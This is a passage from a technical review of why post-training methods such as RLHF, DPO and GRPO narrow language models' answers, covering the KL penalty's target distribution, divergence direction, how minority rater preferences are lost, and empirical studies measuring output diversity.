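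Developers cannot rely on tuning β to make the answers varied. When there are many good answers, each pair generally has its own switching point, the β at which the two are equally likely, so no single β makes all the answers equally likely. A pair has no switching point if the higher-scoring answer is also likelier under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore describe setting β as a choice between higher-scoring answers that are less likely under the reference model and lower-scoring answers that are more likely under it.

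### What happens when the rewards are equal?

When two answers earn the same reward, the last term of the log-ratio formula is zero, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every β. Such ties are usual with a *verifiable reward*, a score from an automatic check. In the example of the household that already has a Misty, the wrong answer's probability approaches zero as β shrinks, and the target approaches 62.5% Smoky and 37.5% Ash, the same ratio as in the reference model.

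Under plain expected reward, every split between Smoky and Ash is equally good, but adding even a very small penalty makes the reference model's split the best.

GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure of the objective in many cases, because they call a solution multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability. If the reference model produces one correct method 99.9% of the time and another 0.1%, the target will too, and lowering β won't help the rarer one. The objective then preserves the reference model's variety among correct answers but leaves the policy as narrow as it was. Much of the disagreement about whether a penalty "prevents collapse" arises because some people mean preserving that variety and others mean making every good answer likely.

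GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of strength η gives a target distribution proportional to exp(R(y)/η), so answers with equal rewards are equally likely. When rewards differ, the target is just as prone to put nearly all its probability on one answer as it is with the KL penalty. At η = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

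GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. They used an ordinary KL penalty and varied its strength, β, and the random seed. All but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the starting model already preferred.

They present this result as support for their analysis, but the target explains only part of it. With equal rewards, the ratio of 1 to 2 should stay the same as in the starting model, so a run that ends on 2 has moved in a direction the target rules out. A run that ends on 1 may also have moved further than the target predicts, unless the starting model hardly ever produced 2. The drift and sampling noise described in the previous section are more likely causes.

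The penalty is often too weak to stop that drift. Since J_β(p) = β log Z − β D(p‖p*), a policy that always gives the answer y falls short of the best possible value by β log(1/p*(y)). In the taken-name example, always answering Smoky at β = 0.001 lowers the objective by 0.001 × log(1.6), or less than 0.0005 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The target gives Ash more than a third of the probability, yet a policy that never answers Ash scores almost as well as the target. Training can therefore produce a model with much less variety than its target.

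### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

Some researchers attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence rather than to β or the rewards. Textbooks call the reverse KL divergence *mode-seeking* because minimising it tends to concentrate a model on one peak, or mode, of the target distribution. They call the forward divergence *mass-covering* because minimising it spreads the model over all the modes. RLHF uses the reverse divergence, so on this view switching to the forward divergence should prevent collapse.

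Two recent papers make this diagnosis about different divergences. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty itself, D(p‖p₀), drives a policy towards one high-probability solution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers the divergence between the policy and a target built from rewards. It argues that methods such as GRPO implicitly minimise this divergence in the reverse direction and so reinforce the first good answer they find.

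GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook intuition holds when the model cannot represent the target. For example, suppose the target for naming a cat is 49% Smoky, 49% Ash and 2% Misty, but the model can only put 98% on one name and 1% on each of the others, or a third on each. The reverse divergence is 0.63 for 98% Smoky and 0.68 for equal thirds, so minimising it gives the concentrated model. The forward divergence is 1.58 for 98% Smoky and 0.32 for equal thirds, so minimising it gives equal thirds. If the model could represent the target, both divergences would be zero there, and minimising either would recover it.

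They count large language models among the flexible families, for which the direction of the divergence shouldn't change the optimum. This is plausible but not certain. Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model with a fixed set of parameters may be unable to represent the target, and a model that uses the same parameters for every prompt can't set each probability independently. The argument also applies only to the end point of training, and developers often stop earlier, when two divergences with the same minimum can still have produced different policies.

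Changing the direction of the *penalty* is a separate matter, because this changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the solution when the penalty is β D(p₀‖p):

p(y) = β p₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the grey cat, the two formulas give these shares of Smoky, Ash and Misty.

| β | Reverse penalty (%) | Forward penalty (%) |
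|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 33 / 16 | 50 / 33 / 17 |
| 0.1 | 37 / 61 / 2 | 33 / 61 / 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 / 99.99 / almost 0 | 4.8 / 94.5 / 0.7 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 / almost 100 / almost 0 | 0.5 / 99.4 / 0.07 |

Both columns end in near-certainty, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that the forward direction doesn't guarantee variety. With equal rewards, the forward penalty also keeps the reference model's ratio. But the table shows a difference that their emphasis on β and reward scale tends to hide. Under the forward penalty, the share of a losing answer shrinks roughly in proportion to β. Under the reverse penalty it shrinks exponentially in 1/β. For two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the forward penalty gives a ratio of about 200 where the reverse penalty gives more than 10⁴³. An answer with a probability of 0.5% is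 rare, but a few hundred samples will usually turn it up. (The same β need not represent the same strength of penalty in the two cases, so the rows aren't a like-for-like contest.)

The experiments on the other side do not isolate the effect of the penalty's direction. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, fell in models trained on verifiable rewards with a reverse penalty, and that a forward penalty improved it. Pass@k also fell in models trained with no penalty, so the reverse penalty isn't necessary for the decline. On problems unlike the training data, the reverse penalty did worse than no penalty, which is evidence that it can do harm. The target formula doesn't explain that harm, because a positive β keeps the optimum closer to the reference model than β = 0 does.

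The successful method in *The Choice of Divergence* also changes more than the direction of the penalty. It divides the prompts into those the starting model already answers almost perfectly and those that are difficult for it. It applies the forward penalty only to the first group, using answers sampled from the starting model, and removes the penalty from the second. The policy therefore keeps training on old correct answers while remaining free to change on the difficult prompts. The gain may come from this rehearsal of old answers, from removing the penalty on difficult prompts, or from the direction. Rehearsal and direction are hard to separate because a forward penalty is an average over the starting model's answers, so training on it brings back answers that the policy has stopped producing.

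The theory in *Beyond Mode Collapse* suggests that collapse comes from the target distribution rather than the direction of the divergence. The paper treats GRPO as the limit of a problem whose target is proportional to exp(R/α), where R is the reward and α, the weight of an entropy bonus, goes to zero. It notes that in this limit the target puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer. Minimising a forward divergence to that target would give the same solution.

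*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes adding a term that compares the policy with exp(R/α) within each group of sampled answers, with α near 1. This changes the target, and the term is a squared error, which is the same in either direction. On difficult optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, the method raised average solution quality, measured against a conventional solver, from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% for problems in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% for problems with images. These figures don't measure variety. The paper also reports that the new method had lower entropy than GRPO, which it interprets as "structured diversity", but lower entropy is hard to count as evidence that the method preserved more answers. Because the groups are sampled from the current policy, the term can't bring back an answer that the policy no longer produces.

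GX-Chen and colleagues come closer to a direct test with their task of producing 1 or 2. Ordinary penalties in both directions failed to preserve variety. Adjusting the rewards so that the target made good answers equally likely helped under either direction, and many runs then produced the two numbers in nearly equal proportions. This is good evidence that choosing the direction alone doesn't prevent collapse, but weaker evidence that direction is unimportant, because the task has two short answers with equal rewards, and both penalties lead to the same ratio between correct answers when rewards are equal. The large difference in the table appears only when rewards differ, as the scores of a learned reward model almost always do. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that some training programs, including GRPO's, may have accidentally estimated the forward divergence instead of the intended reverse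 one, so the name of a penalty doesn't always match the direction a program used.

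## What happens to minority preferences when raters disagree?

One answer can score higher than another because it is better or because more people happen to like it. A reward model records both cases as a gap between two scores. With the KL penalties developers commonly use, the target distribution can give nearly all its probability to an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

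### From a divided vote to a single score

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(60/40), or about 0.405. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the target's odds of A over B are 1.5 to the power 1/β. The target matches the raters' 60/40 split at β = 1, but gives A 98.3% and B 1.7% at β = 0.1.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, where the effect is weakest, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. They also imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the exponentials of the scores match these shares and the reference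 model gives all four answers equal probability, the target distribution at β = 0.1 gives the minimum wage 99.996%.

The score also doesn't show why raters split. Suppose that in one population, 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, while in another, each person picks A 60% of the time. If each person judges the pair once, both populations produce the same data, and two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time in either. The populations can be told apart only by asking the same people again. People in the first would always repeat their choice, while people in the second would repeat it 52% of the time.

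A near-even split may also mean that raters don't much care which answer they get, as in Slocum and colleagues' example of two synonyms. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split gives the favoured word a probability of 98%.

### How often do raters agree?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their hired labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data and 73% in the evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. (Korbak and colleagues quote 68% for the same study.) *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken the screening test. Later figures are similar. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement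 on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, human agreement ranges from about 60% to 74% across eleven kinds of task.

These averages don't show how raters split on any particular comparison. Agreement of 72% could mean that raters split about 83/17 on every pair, or that they are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 56%. With an 83/17 split, and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the target at β = 0.1 would produce the minority's answer about once in nine million samples.

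The summarisation study suggests that much of the disagreement between raters is noise. The researchers had defined the task themselves, yet they agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of comparisons. In cases they discussed, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can produce conformity as well as correct mistakes, but such a large increase is hard to explain if most of the differences were fixed tastes.

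Unclear instructions add to the disagreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an author and a labeler chose the same best text out of four 44% of the time for sentiment and 38% for summaries, compared with 25% by chance. Stiennon and colleagues responded to that project's problems by training their labelers and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Evidence from summaries may not apply to politics or taste, where people can fully understand a question and still disagree.

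### When a pair has only one recorded winner

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, so that they could cover more comparisons with the same effort. The recorded vote on a pair with one label is 100% to 0%, however divided the population is. Collecting several labels only partly fixes this. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will still all choose A about half the time.

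*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines the limiting case, where one answer is preferred 100% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a 100% preference only if the gap between the two answers' scores is infinite. With an infinite gap, the target formula gives the losing answer probability zero at every value of β, so the guarantee that the target keeps every answer possible, which required finite rewards, no longer holds.

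In practice, the gaps between a reward model's scores usually stay finite, because one network has to score all the pairs and developers usually regularise it or stop its training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this imperfect fit helps keep the RLHF-trained model close to the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, lacks this protection. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons with a classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preferences, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty.

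For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where

h = log [p(y_w)/p(y_l)] − log [p₀(y_w)/p₀(y_l)]

is the distance that training has moved the log ratio of the two answers away from the reference model. If the data contain only one winner for the pair, the loss keeps falling as h grows and has no minimum. β affects only how far the model must move for a given fit. A fitted preference of 99% takes h = 4.6 at β = 1 and h = 46 at β = 0.1, and in both cases a larger h would lower the loss further.

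Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the use of log odds as a reward, under which raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. They propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which rewards an answer with the plain probability that raters prefer it to an answer from a comparison distribution. This reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty still limits the policy when the vote is unanimous. The table shows the share of A under each target if the reference model gives A and B equal probability and the comparison answers are split equally between them.

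| Raters who prefer A | RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 99.3% |

IPO still gives the losing answer some probability in the last row, but it doesn't reproduce the raters' shares. It understates the majority's share at β = 1 and overstates it at β = 0.1. Its solution also depends on the comparison distribution, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) emphasises, so an answer's reward depends partly on which other answers developers pair it with.

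*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO's loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two compared answers. Both answers could become much less likely, and some third text much more likely, without changing that ratio. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's solution is unique, but they assume that the comparisons cover every answer the reference model can produce. No real dataset comes close to that, so the objection is serious in practice.

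### Preference collapse and preference matching

A policy's answers can depart from the raters' shares even when β isn't low. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) assume a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly and set β = 1. The target's odds are then the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds, so the target matches the raters only if the reference model gives the answers equal probability.

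Suppose the reference model gives B 99% and A 1%, while 60% of raters prefer A. The target at β = 1 still gives B 98.5%. If the reference model gives A zero probability, no finite reward can make the target give it any. Xiao and colleagues call it *preference collapse* when the policy virtually disregards a minority's preference. The same mechanism can also override a majority, as it does in the example above.

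Lowering β can't correct this for every pair at once. In this example, the target gives A a probability of 37% at β = 0.1, the desired 60% at β ≈ 0.081, and almost 100% at β = 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues therefore look for a different penalty. They want the policy to satisfy

p(y|x) = exp(R(x,y)) / Σ exp(R(x,y′)),

so that the relative probability of any two answers equals the Bradley–Terry preference between them. Suppose the objective is Σ pᵢ(rᵢ + f(pᵢ)) for some unknown function f. At the optimum, rᵢ + f(pᵢ) + pᵢf′(pᵢ) must be the same for every answer. In the desired policy rᵢ equals log pᵢ plus a constant, so f(p) + pf′(p) must equal −log p plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of pf(p), and integrating gives f(p) = −log p, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log p is the entropy, so *preference matching* amounts to maximising reward plus an entropy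 bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. It also relies on the reward model, and the policy will match that model's errors as closely as it matches real preferences.

The plain version failed on real text. With OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, its output had a perplexity of about 2,300, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, and the high value here went with unnatural text. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of possible texts. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Lowering a string's reward by 20 divides its weight by only about 500 million, so the nonsense strings can together still outweigh the sensible ones.

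Their practical version applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and keeps the ordinary penalty elsewhere. They used a KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the policy and the reward model on pairs of generated answers. This divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

This is an improvement on their measure, but it doesn't establish that the models represented more opinions. The measure compares the models with a reward model rather than with people, and it applies to exact texts. A long text can be very improbable even if the opinion it expresses is common, because people can word the same opinion in many ways. The practical version also typically had lower entropy than ordinary RLHF. In the best-matching OPT run, entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.71 and the average answer grew from 110 to 229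 tokens.

### Separate weights for variety and the reference model

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but stop a single β from controlling everything. Their method, *Soft Preference Learning*, gives the entropy part of the KL penalty its own weight α and leaves β on the part that favours answers likely under the reference model. For two answers, the optimum is proportional to

p₀(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

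Here p is the share of raters who prefer the answer y. Ordinary RLHF is the case α = β. At α = 1 the raters' shares enter unchanged, and a small β keeps the reference model's influence low. Take the earlier example's reference model, which favours the other answer over A by 99/1, and a 60/40 vote for A. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, A gets 49%, which is much closer to its 60% vote share than the 1.5% it gets at α = β = 1.

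Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of minority answers. This is slightly misleading, since removing the penalty would leave only the majority's answer. The formula supports the narrower claim that developers who lower β to let the model move further from the reference model also shrink the entropy bonus.

One experiment compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human comparisons and sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine combinations of measures than DPO with a raised sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each token. The diversity measures capture how much answers differ, not whether their proportions match a population's opinions.

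The best results came from values of α between the ordinary DPO setting and the proportional setting, α = 1, by which point quality had begun to decline. Slocum and colleagues suggest noise in the data as one reason. If some votes are mistakes, giving extra weight to the majority removes some of them. In mathematics tests with up to 128 attempts per problem, the new method did best on hard problems, where an unpopular approach may be the one that works, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium ones.

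### Should answers follow the shares of opinion?

Slocum and colleagues argue that a model should reflect the range of opinion, because one that gives millions of people only the majority's view on income inequality may strengthen a view that is already dominant. Sampling answers in proportion to raters' votes would let each position reach some readers. It also suits uses that collect many answers, such as simulating a survey, because the proportions then reflect how raters' opinions are divided.

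The case for preserving minority preferences is weaker when the disagreement comes from error. If a fifth of raters prefer an answer with a false claim, few people would want a model to make that claim to a fifth of its users. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is some evidence that, on their task, the majority was closer to the intended standard than a single rater was.

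Proportional sampling also raises the question of whose proportions to use, because a policy that matched its labelers' votes perfectly could still misrepresent its users. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey for the summarisation study, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and none was over 60.

A person who asks a model once sees only one answer. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80. A model that samples its recommendation could suggest the vegan dish under either split. The chain would learn more from an answer that reported the split. A model that gave this answer every time would have collapsed to one response, but that response would still show the minority preference.

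Whether reward training favours such an answer depends on the raters. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, and a third answer, C, explains both positions. If everyone ranks their own side first and C second, A beats C by 60 to 40 and a low β still leads to A. If more than a sixth of A's supporters rank C first instead, C beats both A and B. Comparing only A and B can't distinguish these cases, so developers would have to ask raters to judge answers like C as well.

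## How much narrower do models become, and which steps of training cause it?

In most comparisons, a model's answers to a given prompt are less varied after post-training. How much less depends heavily on how variety is measured, and the reward objective is only one possible cause. An early case that shaped the discussion involved a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

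In 2022 a writer known as Janus published "Mysteries of mode collapse", a post about text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. The older model davinci, which had only been pre-trained, spread its answers more evenly. Janus suspected that RLHF had caused the narrowing. OpenAI had said little about how it trained text-davinci-002, and it later emerged that the company had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples instead of using RLHF.

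*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later LessWrong post, compares text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, two from Janus and two imitating a Python session and a command line, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. In another of Janus's examples, text-davinci-002 tended to end a story with the narrator leaving. The older davinci model ended it the same way in six of ten attempts.

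This is weak evidence that RLHF has no special effect. All four prompts asked for a random number, and the post measures only the entropy of the next token. One commenter replied that text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002, and that next-token entropy could miss this. A model's stories can vary widely along the way, with high entropy at each turn, and still always end at a wedding party. The stories of one OpenAI model did always end that way after too much training for positive sentiment.

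The post also argues that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model's entropy close to its reference model's. A small divergence limits the change in entropy, but the post concedes that this limit may be too loose to matter. For example, a policy that always answers Ash has zero entropy but only a modest divergence from the reference model.

The episode also doesn't show that ratings are harmless. Fine-tuning on highly rated samples is distribution fitting, but the ratings determine which samples the model fits. In the earlier example of a judge who accepts or rejects cat names, a model fitted to the accepted names would reach the RLHF target without any reinforcement learning.

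### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measures count repeated wording. An n-gram is a run of n words, and a set of answers scores high if few of its n-grams repeat. "Call it Smoky" and "How about Smoky?" contain five different words out of six, while "Call it Smoky" and "Call it Ash" contain four out of six. The first pair scores higher, even though both of its answers suggest the same name. Longer texts repeat more n-grams, so researchers often use a version that corrects for length.

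Other measures are meant to compare meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the model represents the texts as alike. Averaging this over pairs of answers scores the whole set. But answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, which raises their similarity whatever ideas they express. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Averaging also hides how the similarities are distributed, so a set with one dominant idea and a few outliers can have the same average as a set of mild rewordings.

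Entropy depends on what counts as one answer. When it is measured over exact texts, every rewording counts as a new answer. Researchers can instead group the texts by idea first. The exponential of the entropy is then the *effective number* of ideas, meaning how many equally common ideas would give the same entropy. For example, if a model suggests three cat names 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the effective number is about 2.8.

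The most direct measure is the number of distinct acceptable answers in a sample. Counting them requires one rule for which answers are acceptable and another for which are the same. Researchers can check both for programs by running the code, but for stories they need people or a trained model to judge. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark for varied output, uses a classifier trained on human judgements of whether two answers are equivalent. Schaeffer and colleagues report its accuracy as 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The count also depends on the sample size, since a sample of 32 answers will usually miss one that has a probability of 1%.

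These measures can give different results for the same answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of directions in which each model's embeddings spread rose by 66%, but the effective number of ideas went from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Summaries before and after RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured variety before and after the reward step. They trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They then trained the SFT model to score well with the reward model, with β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model without altering the model's probabilities.

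After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less, as measured by their wording and by embedding similarity. A third measure, which uses another model to check how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models. These are the results for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters. Higher values mean more variety.

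| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1 minus embedding similarity | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction score | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The average similarity between two summaries of the same post rose from 0.55 to 0.94, so the 16 summaries of each post must have been nearly identical. Summaries of different posts were as varied as before, so nearly all the remaining variety came from the prompts.

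The LLaMA model also lost a little variety across posts. To test whether the reward model was responsible, Kirk and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which involves the same reward model but no further training. They drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Measured by wording and embedding similarity, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as the SFT model's. This suggests that the reinforcement learning caused the loss across posts, rather than selection by reward.

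Raising β made the summaries less varied and generally worse. Under the target formula, a higher β should make them more varied, which suggests that the trained policies did not closely match their targets.

In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the RLHF and SFT models. They suspect their measures are the reason, since these suit short texts, and they note that RLHF models also write longer answers. The SFT model may also have been narrow already, because it was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, which is itself an RLHF model.

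It is also unclear how much anyone loses when 16 summaries of one post come out alike. A summary has to report the post's content, and Kirk and colleagues write that variety matters less in summarisation than in a chatbot. The RLHF summaries also scored higher than the SFT ones with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Which training step narrows the answers?

Finding which training step narrows a model requires comparing models from successive steps of the same training process. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to versions trained by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. One task was to write any program that accepts a given kind of input (108 prompts, 32 programs per prompt), and the other was to write a story (100 prompts).

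The table gives changes in variety as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.8 is already considered large by convention. The measure for programs is embedding similarity. For stories, a language model judged how much the themes and concepts overlapped. Neither measure accounts for quality.

| Comparison | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | −0.42 (not significant) | −2.61 |
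| SFT to DPO | −1.52 | −1.61 |
| SFT to reinforcement learning | −2.29 | −4.67 |

Programs lost most of their diversity after SFT. For stories, SFT alone caused a large loss of diversity, and training on preferences or rewards added to it. No single step accounts for the narrowing in both tasks, and an experiment that compares only the base model with the finished one can't separate the effects of the individual steps.

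DPO is hard to rank against reinforcement learning from these figures, because some of the models in the last row had gone through DPO before reinforcement learning. A direct comparison of the two found almost no difference for programs and a modest further loss for stories (d = −0.40). The samples are also small, since only three models with reinforcement learning had an SFT version from the same developers, and each was tested with three prompt templates, giving nine pairs. Cohen's d measures how consistent a difference is across such pairs, but not how many ideas a user would lose.

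*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also follows a series of models through the steps of a controlled training run. It distinguishes the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward training affect the two differently. This difference may partly explain why the LessWrong post, which looked at next tokens, and Kirk and colleagues, who looked at whole summaries, came to different conclusions about RLHF.

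DPO can narrow a model's answers even among those that earn the same reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. A reply earned 1 if it was in the right format and 0 otherwise. Of 10,000 replies from the starting model, more than 10% used the name Astrid. DPO training, with correctly formatted replies as winners and badly formatted ones as losers, reduced variety.

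The loss of variety was greater when DPO used fresh replies from the current model than when it used a fixed set from the starting model. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that with fresh replies, the training data become narrower along with the model. The personas had equal rewards, so a perfect solution of the penalised objective would have kept their original proportions. The extra narrowing must therefore have come from the training process rather than from a preference for particular personas. However, the experiment used a single prompt, which may make a model narrow faster than ordinary training does.

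### Counting only the good answers

A base model can score high on variety because many of its answers are useless, and random characters would score higher still. Shypula and colleagues therefore also measured *effective* variety, which takes quality into account. A program counts as valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input, and two valid programs count as different if their results differ on at least one input. For stories, they multiplied the judge's rating of how different two stories are by the quality of each.

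Effective variety instead rose from SFT to reinforcement learning, for both programs (d = 2.49) and stories (d = 2.76). It also rose from SFT to DPO for stories (d = 0.96), but the smaller rise for programs was not significant. SFT models had more effective variety than base models.

Shypula and colleagues found that models trained on preferences produced more duplicates among their valid programs, but so many more valid programs that the total variety still rose. Suppose, for illustration, that an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 work and all 10 do different things. After reward training, 28 programs work, but they do only 14 different things. The trained model repeats itself more but still gives the user four more distinct working programs.

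The diversity measure for programs compares them in pairs and, as defined, counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken code the other half would score about 0.5 out of 1, although it produced only one usable program. This boost disappears as a model approaches 100% valid programs, so it puts very reliable models at a disadvantage and doesn't explain why reward-trained models scored higher at high validity. The measure for stories avoids the problem because a story of zero quality adds nothing to the score.

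On this evidence, a user who takes 32 unfiltered samples is better off with the trained model, but one who can easily discard bad answers and draw many more samples may prefer the earlier model, because its good answers repeat less often.

### Are models in current use narrow?

When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes in 2023, more than 90% of the 1,008 jokes they collected were repeats of the same 25. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They reported that in 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

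Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor task with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, collecting 50 answers from each model on each of 12 topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the earlier study. The newest models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI's newest was GPT-4.1. Claude Fable 5 labelled the metaphors but was not tested. The result therefore covers several models from early 2026, though not the strongest now available.

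These similarity figures overstate how often models repeat an idea. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Pairs chosen without regard to their ideas therefore exceeded the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This difference is real, but much smaller than a comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

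Labelling the ideas in the answers gives a clearer picture. Of the 750 answers about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the earlier study, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% weaving. So the two clusters were one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics.

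A river in four answers out of five may not be too many, since the metaphor is ancient and common and many people would use it too. A model fitted perfectly to human answers might therefore also concentrate on it. Neither study collected enough human answers to check. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Because both studies tested finished models, they also can't show whether pre-training, SFT or reward training produced the preference for rivers.

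Lake and colleagues argued in 2024 that some of the missing variety has moved inside the answers, because a longer answer may combine points that were previously spread over several samples. The time metaphors are a clear example. Of the 750 answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 distinct metaphors appeared only in those lists. The effective number of metaphors is 6.2 when every metaphor is counted, but only 1.9 among answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% of which used the river.

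An answer that offers a menu of metaphors gives the reader more variety than an answer with only one, though someone who asks for a metaphor ten separate times may get a river each time. The study did not include the models' base versions, so it can't show that post-training moved variety into the menus. Most of the menus also came from just 5 of the 15 models.

### Causes other than the reward objective

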